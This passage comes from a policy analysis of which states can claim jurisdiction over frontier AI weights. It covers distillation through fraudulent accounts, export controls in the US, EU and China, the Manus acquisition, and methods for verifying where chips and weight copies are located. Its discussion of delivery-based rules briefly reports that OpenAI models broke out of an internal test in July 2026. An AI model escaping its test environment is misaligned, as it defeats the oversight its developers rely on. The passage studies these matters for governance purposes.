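where q(t) is the probability that the student gives to that token. If the teacher's full set of probabilities p(v) is available, the program can use −Σ p(v) log q(v), summed over every possible next token v. That conveys much more per token, because it also shows which alternatives the teacher nearly chose. Closed developers mostly withhold these probabilities, so outsiders have to work from the text.

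A model's output text is often enough to imitate it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tested this in January 2025 by training a published 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own large model, R1. The trained model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a 2024 mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead had the same base model learn by trial and error, without R1's answers, the model solved 47 per cent.

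In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) needed far less. They trained another 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from Google's Gemini, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model's score on the same contest rose from about 27 to 50 per cent. Both experiments started with a capable published model and tested it on mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

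Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on distillation without permission. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The figures measure how much text the companies collected, but not how much it improved their models.

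The text from all 16 million exchanges would still take up far less space than the weights. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, it would come to 32 billion tokens, or about 128 gigabytes, less than a twentieth of the 2.8-terabyte example file. BIS's 2025 storage conditions would have done little to stop someone from collecting it. They required operators to secure their connections against "model extraction attacks", but BIS did not say whether that covered asking a large number of ordinary questions.

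BIS's method of counting operations could in principle cover imitation, because it included the operations used to train the teacher once the teacher's private text made up more than a tenth of the student's training data. But 32 billion tokens is about 0.2 per cent of the 15.5 trillion that Moonshot used to train Kimi K2, so a developer could take a great deal of text from a teacher and stay far below that threshold.

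### What imitation cannot copy

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that student models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style and were liked by human raters. But they hardly improved on tasks that the collected answers did not cover. Later students have done much better, partly because they start from stronger models and learn from full chains of reasoning. They are still limited, however, because they learn most about what their developers thought to ask and the teacher model would answer.

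Anthropic's classifiers block requests that look like hacking, so an imitator would collect few answers about hacking. This may help explain why Kimi K3 was nearly level with closed models at programming but far behind at writing exploits. This is only a guess, since Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 less on hacking.

An imitator is hard to pursue through export rules. BIS's 2014 opinion treats the use of a program on an American server as a service, and no file leaves the developer. The imitator's weights are not copied from the original model, so an investigator could not match the two files as with a stolen copy. Using fraudulent accounts breaks the provider's terms of service, but a lawsuit against a company in Beijing is unlikely to achieve much.

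The US government has threatened to act against companies instead. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that open release did not excuse taking American intellectual property, and that distillation amounting to theft could lead to sanctions or a place on the Entity List. BIS can list a company without proving that it broke export rules, but it needs specific facts showing that the company is acting against US national security or foreign policy. A model provider's account records might supply those facts.

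Gomes lists technical defences, including watermarks in a model's output and secure hardware that protects the weights. Secure hardware does not prevent imitation, because the imitator takes only the model's answers. Watermarks may help show afterwards that a student model learned from a particular teacher. To prevent distillation, a provider has to notice that thousands of accounts are asking related questions and close those accounts, without cutting off customers who ask a lot of questions for ordinary reasons.

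## Should states tie jurisdiction to training, storage or delivery?

An export licence can restrict little once a developer has published a model or a rival has imitated it. A state that wants to control a closed model therefore has to act while the developer still controls the copies. Which states can act, and how early, depends on whether their laws tie jurisdiction to training, storage or delivery.

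Suppose a company is based in state A. It rents chips in B to train a frontier model, stores the finished weights in C, and runs a copy in D for customers in E. The chips use technology from F. Only C and E have signed an agreement on frontier AI, which requires safety tests and guarded storage for any model trained with 10^26 or more operations. The company would like to avoid the cost of the tests and the storage.

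### Who can claim the company's model?

B, where the training takes place, has the least disputed claim, because the data centre is on its territory. It can also act before the model exists, by requiring a permit for the run, inspecting the site while the chips are working, and ordering the operator to stop. Cloud companies already record much of the evidence, such as chip-hours and power use, for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable today, but they cover one provider at a time and leave out machines that developers own.

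The company can avoid B's rules by training in a more lenient country, a form of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls regulatory arbitrage. It can also split the run between countries. If it does 6 × 10^25 operations in B, copies the half-trained weights to another country and does 6 × 10^25 more there, the model exceeds the agreement's threshold although neither country has hosted 10^26 operations. Officials in B could easily miss this. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had no independent way to check the compute figures developers report, and that software for recognising AI training becomes less accurate when developers spread a run over several providers.

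Under a storage rule, C, where the company stores the weights, gains authority when the file arrives and loses it when the last copy leaves. Its officials need to find either a readable copy on a machine in C or an encrypted copy and the person who holds the key. The company can easily escape that authority because it already runs a copy in D and could move its backups there in under an hour without any customer noticing.

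Under a rule based on the recipient, jurisdiction depends on what the recipient gets. In this case, only the company itself receives the weights, while the customers in E receive answers. If E's law covers only copies of the file, E has no claim to jurisdiction. It can regulate the service instead, as the EU does in its AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever that company is based. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls on running models, explains that such laws bind a foreign provider only if it sells into the territory or operates there.

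The company could leave E's market, or sell through a reseller in D, leaving E's officials to determine who actually supplies the service. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) cites a prediction that companies will exploit the AI Act's geographical scope to keep serving EU customers without meeting its requirements.

State A, where the company has its headquarters, can act at any time and can get most of the evidence it needs from a company register. Its authority also covers what the company does with the model in its own offices. The obvious way for a company to escape that authority is to move its headquarters, which a Chinese start-up has tried.

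### Moving the headquarters: the Manus case

Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus. The journalist Rong (2026) put the price at $2 billion to $2.5 billion in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026) reported that China's National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the purchase on 27 April 2026 and told all parties to withdraw.

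The commission used China's security review of foreign investment. Under that procedure, officials can order the parties to sell shares or assets and return to the situation before the deal, according to the International Bar Association's *The Meta-Manus deal*. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* questioned how Beijing could enforce such an order when neither company was in China. Trivium suggested that Beijing might have to add rules with heavier consequences, such as export controls with criminal penalties.

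In August Manus announced that it had ended the arrangement with Meta and would again operate independently. Presumably people on both sides still had something to lose in China, even though neither company was headquartered there. By then China had also widened its outbound-investment rules to cover technology, talent and intellectual property of Chinese origin, even in companies incorporated abroad, according to The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade*.

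A company that has already built its technology in one state may remain under that state's jurisdiction after moving its headquarters. But a stricter state has no earlier tie to rely on if a company incorporates in a lenient state from the start and does its hiring and training outside the stricter state.

### The chips, and all five factors together

F, where the chip technology comes from, can act at two points. Before training, it can block the export of chips to B, which requires knowing only who is buying them. After training, it can claim authority over the weights, as the United States did in 2025, but that claim is much more open to dispute, and F would have to prove which chips were used to train them. The company can avoid both controls by using chips made without F's technology, if it can get good enough ones.

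| Connecting factor | State with authority | When it can act | Evidence it needs | How the company could escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of training | B | Before and during the run | Chip-hours, power use, count of operations | Train elsewhere, or split the run |
| Place of storage | C, and D while a copy runs there | From a copy's arrival until its removal | A copy on a local machine, and who holds the key | Keep every copy in other countries |
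| Recipient | E, if its law covers access as well as copies | When the company offers the service | Who the customers are and who supplies them | Use a reseller, or give up the market |
| Developer's headquarters | A | At any time | Company register and ownership records | Incorporate elsewhere, preferably early |
| Origin of the chips | F | When the chips are sold, and later on disputed grounds | Sales records, or proof of which chips trained the file | Use chips from another source |

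A, B and F have the early claims, and none of them has signed the agreement. C and E have signed it, but they can act only once a finished model arrives or its owner starts selling access.

### The case for following the model

If jurisdiction follows the model, C can apply the agreement to weights that come from a country outside the agreement. Even if A and B required nothing of the company, C can insist on safety tests before it lets the company keep the weights on its territory or pass them to someone else. The company gains little by training in a lenient country if it later needs a data centre in a strict one. BIS made a similar argument in 2025 when it wrote that a dangerous model was equally dangerous wherever it was trained.

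If jurisdiction follows the model, it is also clear which law applies to the split run. Under a rule based on the place of training, B and the second country could each say that the other hosted the decisive half, or both could claim the whole model. But the company has one set of weights when the run ends, and C can apply its law to them without deciding how much of the training happened in each country.

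Later changes to a model raise a similar problem. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* describes a model whose original training probably broke EU data protection law because it used residents' personal data, and raises the question of how regulators should treat someone who independently fine-tunes it for a local purpose. Under a rule that follows the model, the adapted weights keep the status of the original. That rule is simple to state but hard on a small firm, which may be unable to find out how the original developer trained the model.

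Officials can also learn more from a finished model than from a training plan. B can count operations in advance, but the count only roughly predicts what the model will be able to do. C can have testers try to make the model write an exploit or design a toxin.

### The case against it

By the time C can test the weights, the dangerous ability already exists. Even if C rejects the file after testing it, the company still has its copy in B, and a thief may have one too. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, therefore puts the controls earlier and expects national regimes to require risk assessments and approval before a frontier training run, data centre audits, and independent evaluation throughout training. Only the state where the training takes place can easily do all of this.

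Control at delivery comes in time to address misuse by customers, because they can't misuse a model before they have access to it. It comes too late to address theft from the training site or damage the model does while its developer is still testing it.

The company may also never deliver the model to anyone. It could keep the weights in B and use them to write software, trade shares or design its next model. C and E would have no claim to jurisdiction, because no file would arrive and no customer would buy anything. Harm can begin without delivery, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test for which the company had reduced their safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that regulators focus on the terms under which companies release models to the public and pay too little attention to how companies deploy them. Internal use seems the most serious objection to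 basing jurisdiction on delivery, because a more careful definition of delivery would not resolve it.

The third weakness is that the file may never enter a member state. Our company needs C only for storage. If it keeps its backups in D, where it already runs the model, C loses its claim, but the customers in E still get the same answers.

### Does combining the factors repair this?

C and E could write the agreement so that training, storage, headquarters or customers in a member state would each be enough to bring the company under it. If the company moved its storage to D, its customers in E would still keep it under the agreement, and it would have to give up those customers as well to get out.

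A company that wants to make money would often comply instead, since an agreement that included several large markets would be expensive to avoid. But the combined rule still doesn't cover anyone who needs nothing from the members. *Beyond Training* notes that national rules of this kind do not reach a state that runs models on its own machines. They also don't reach our company if it trains the model in B and uses it only there.

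More connecting factors also produce more conflicts. Suppose C requires the company to give a testing laboratory a full copy of the weights, while A forbids it to send the weights abroad without a licence. The company cannot obey both unless A grants the licence. An agreement would need an order of priority. For example, the member state where the training took place could approve the model, and the others could accept its tests. If the training took place outside the agreement, the first member state that the model reached, as a file or as a service, could approve it instead.

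The members need B to join if they are to deal with in-house use. Belfield proposes using such states' need for chips to bring them in. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would monitor national rules, and under a Secure Chips Agreement only countries that complied could import the most advanced chips. In our case, F would also have to sign. It would then refuse to supply chips to B until B accepted inspections, so B would become a member before the training began.

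Robert Trager and colleagues suggested a related plan in 2023. An international body would certify whole jurisdictions, and members would refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified jurisdictions or to import goods made with their AI. The import ban would put pressure on a state that makes its own chips, but it would be hard to apply because a customs officer can't see which model was used to design a car.

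Both plans combine the place of training with something a state outside the agreement wants. They work less well against a state that already has the chips or can make them. Ansari warns that the period in which a few manufacturers dominate advanced chips is getting shorter, and that the tools for checking compliance will take years to develop.

States without their own frontier developers would want something in return for joining. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that these states negotiate guaranteed access to frontier models. The American order of June 2026 made that demand more pressing. Joining has drawbacks even for willing members. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists limits on sovereignty, less room for regulatory experiments, and long negotiations between governments with different priorities.

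### The Wassenaar Arrangement

C and E could build on the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, through which 42 states already agree on lists of dual-use goods and technology. The members include the United States, Russia and nearly all of the EU, but not China or Israel. They decide by consensus, normally at a meeting each December. Each member then writes the changes into its own law and makes its own decisions on licences.

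A Wassenaar entry for model weights would give C and E a common definition, but it would not oblige C to refuse a sale that E thought dangerous. The drafters would also have to decide whether weights are software or technology. The Wassenaar lists treat software as programs, and technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Weights don't fit either description neatly, though BIS classed them as technology in 2025.

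Changes can take years. In December 2013 the members agreed to control certain products for breaking into computers. In 2015 BIS proposed rules to apply this in the United States, and security researchers objected that the wording would cover ordinary work such as reporting a flaw to a colleague abroad. The members narrowed the text in 2017, and BIS issued its rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original decision. By comparison, BIS announced that it would withdraw the US control on model weights only four months after publishing it.

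Consensus has become harder since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, because Russia can block any addition. Some members have responded by adopting the same controls separately. In September 2024, for example, the United States restricted exports of quantum computers and some chip-making technology, but waived the licence requirement for countries with equivalent controls. C and E could quickly do the same, but the controls would bind only the states that adopt them, and a company trying to avoid the rules would seldom choose one of those states.

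### Electronic transfers under EU law

Under the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, sending controlled software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU counts as an export, and so does making it available electronically to someone outside. The exporter is whoever decides to send the material or make it available.

If C were an EU member and D were not, our company would therefore be exporting when it copied the weights from C to its own servers in D. A transfer between two EU members normally needs no licence unless the item is on a list of especially sensitive items. The company could therefore normally move the weights from France to Poland without a licence, and the EU would in effect treat its 27 members as one place of storage.

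The EU updated its control list in September 2025, partly to add items that Russia's opposition had kept off the Wassenaar lists, but it included no entry for model weights. A licence requirement for weights would therefore have to come from a member state's own list or from the general provisions of the EU's dual-use regulation, which cover weapons of mass destruction and military use in countries under an arms embargo.

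A more basic obstacle to making the law follow the model is that the regulation applies when an item leaves the EU. When our company uploads weights from B to C, they are entering the EU, so export law gives C no grounds to stop or test them. C would have to rely on another law, such as the AI Act. That act applies only once the company offers the model on the EU market, and merely keeping a backup in C does not count as doing so.

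### China's controls

China proposed its own control on advanced models on 16 October 2026. In Announcement 48, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology said they planned to add 23 AI technologies to the national catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted (Ministry of Commerce, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November.

According to Rong, the draft restricts a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of three tests. It was trained with at least 10^26 operations, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks among the world's ten most capable models. The first test uses the same threshold BIS used in 2025. The second would probably cover a closed model of Kimi K3's design, which the first would not. The third has the same problem as the American moving floor, because someone has to choose the ranking and a model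 can drop out of the top ten whenever a rival releases a better one.

The draft also restricts models that developers train on China's "important data" and then offer as a service. It bans all exports of models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category.

In CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a transcript of answers to reporters, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the main test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers meets this test, but letting foreigners query it through an app, website or API does not. A Chinese developer that installs the model on its own cloud abroad, or in a similarly low-risk setting, may qualify for an automatic licence.

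Suppose C were China. Our company could serve its customers in E from C without a licence. It could probably get an automatic licence to copy the weights to its own servers in D, but it would need an ordinary licence to sell a copy to a customer in E. The American rule of 2025 distinguished copies from queries in much the same way.

The Chinese draft exempts models that are already public, as the American rule did, but it treats new releases differently. Openly releasing a new restricted model would count as an export under an automatic licence. The spokesperson said developers could report a release and go ahead almost at once. Beijing would therefore learn of a release while it could still prevent it. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a 22 October report by an account affiliated with state media that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly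 and license them for use overseas.

Chinese companies' closed models have no such exemption. Rong points out that Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters and is not public, so it would be restricted, whereas Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro would be exempt because anyone can already download them.

Until the catalogue is final, exporters of the listed technologies must register before they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad, or let its owner or controller become a foreign entity. A purchase like Meta's might now have to comply with export law as well as pass investment review, much as Trivium suggested in April.

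None of these conditions covers a later transfer between two foreign countries, though the ministry can add cases by notice. The Chinese rules therefore do not clearly apply if a buyer in D passes its copy to a firm in E. They control transfers at the border, with few of the American rule's extraterritorial claims.

China and the United States have thus adopted some of the same rules, including the 10^26 figure and the distinction between copying a model and querying it. This could help them draft a joint agreement, but the two governments have mainly been trying to keep their technology from each other. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in September they set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about advanced AI incidents. These would be useful if a model escaped or someone stole it, but neither requires a government to open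 a data centre to inspectors.

### What can inspectors verify?

Inspectors can check where a chip is. In 2024 Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, then at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed measuring how quickly a chip answers a message from a trusted server at a known location. The server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so

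distance ≤ speed of light × response time ÷ 2

If the answer arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 600 kilometres away, since light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to travel there and back. In practice the limit is closer to 400 kilometres, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem nearer. The test fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in a device next to the server. Nvidia developed optional location software for its customers in 2025.

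In our case, this would help establish that the rented chips are in B, and therefore that the training takes place there rather than in a neighbouring state. It would not show what the chips were computing or where the weights went afterwards. For that, B would need something like the counters Ansari describes. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed those counters to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's built-in software.

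An auditor can also check whether a particular copy is where the company says it is. The auditor picks random sections of the file, adds a fresh random number, and asks the server in C for a digital fingerprint of the result. A server without the file can't produce the right answer. As with chips, a quick reply suggests that the copy is nearby.

It is even possible to show that one machine no longer holds the file. In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described a method for small devices: the inspector fills the whole memory with random data and then asks for the data back. If the device returns all of it, there was no room for anything else. For a server with 10 terabytes of storage and a connection of 10 gigabits per second, sending the data would take

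(10^13 × 8) ÷ 10^10 = 8,000 seconds

or about two and a quarter hours, and reading it back would take as long again. The inspector has to know the machine's true capacity, since a hidden drive would defeat the test. The company also has to stop using the machine for the day.

These methods work on machines that the company has shown to the inspector. No known method proves that no other copy exists. Copying leaves the original unchanged, so the file in C holds no record of it. An encrypted copy looks like random data, its owner can split it among several disks, and an unplugged drive sends no signal that anyone could time. To rule out another copy, an inspector would have to search every storage device in the world at the same time, because the owner could move the copy during the search.

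This is why the comparison with the IAEA works better for chips than for weights. Ansari argues that hardware used to enforce a treaty can be breakable as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find, and cites the IAEA as the model. But nuclear inspectors also rely on the material being impossible to copy. They compare what entered a plant with what left it and what remains, and investigate if there is a shortage. Inspectors can count chips this way, but they can't count copies of a file.

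If a system logs every time someone reads the weights, an auditor can look for transfers that nobody declared. But the log has to be complete from the first day of training, and it can't show what someone with permission to read the weights did with them next.

Another approach is to make extra copies useless. The company could keep the weights encrypted and release the key only to approved chips, which would decrypt the model internally. Gomes also lists "single-instance enforcement", which would prevent more than one protected copy from running at a time. The inspector would then have to trust the chips and find out who controlled the keys, which is a smaller task than searching the world for files. The inspector would still need to know that nobody had saved a readable copy before the protection began, and our company finished training in B, outside the agreement, before C's inspectors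 saw the file.

C and E could require the company to declare every copy, with heavy penalties for undeclared ones. To discover an undeclared copy, they would mostly depend on an employee reporting it or a customer noticing that someone else was selling the same model.
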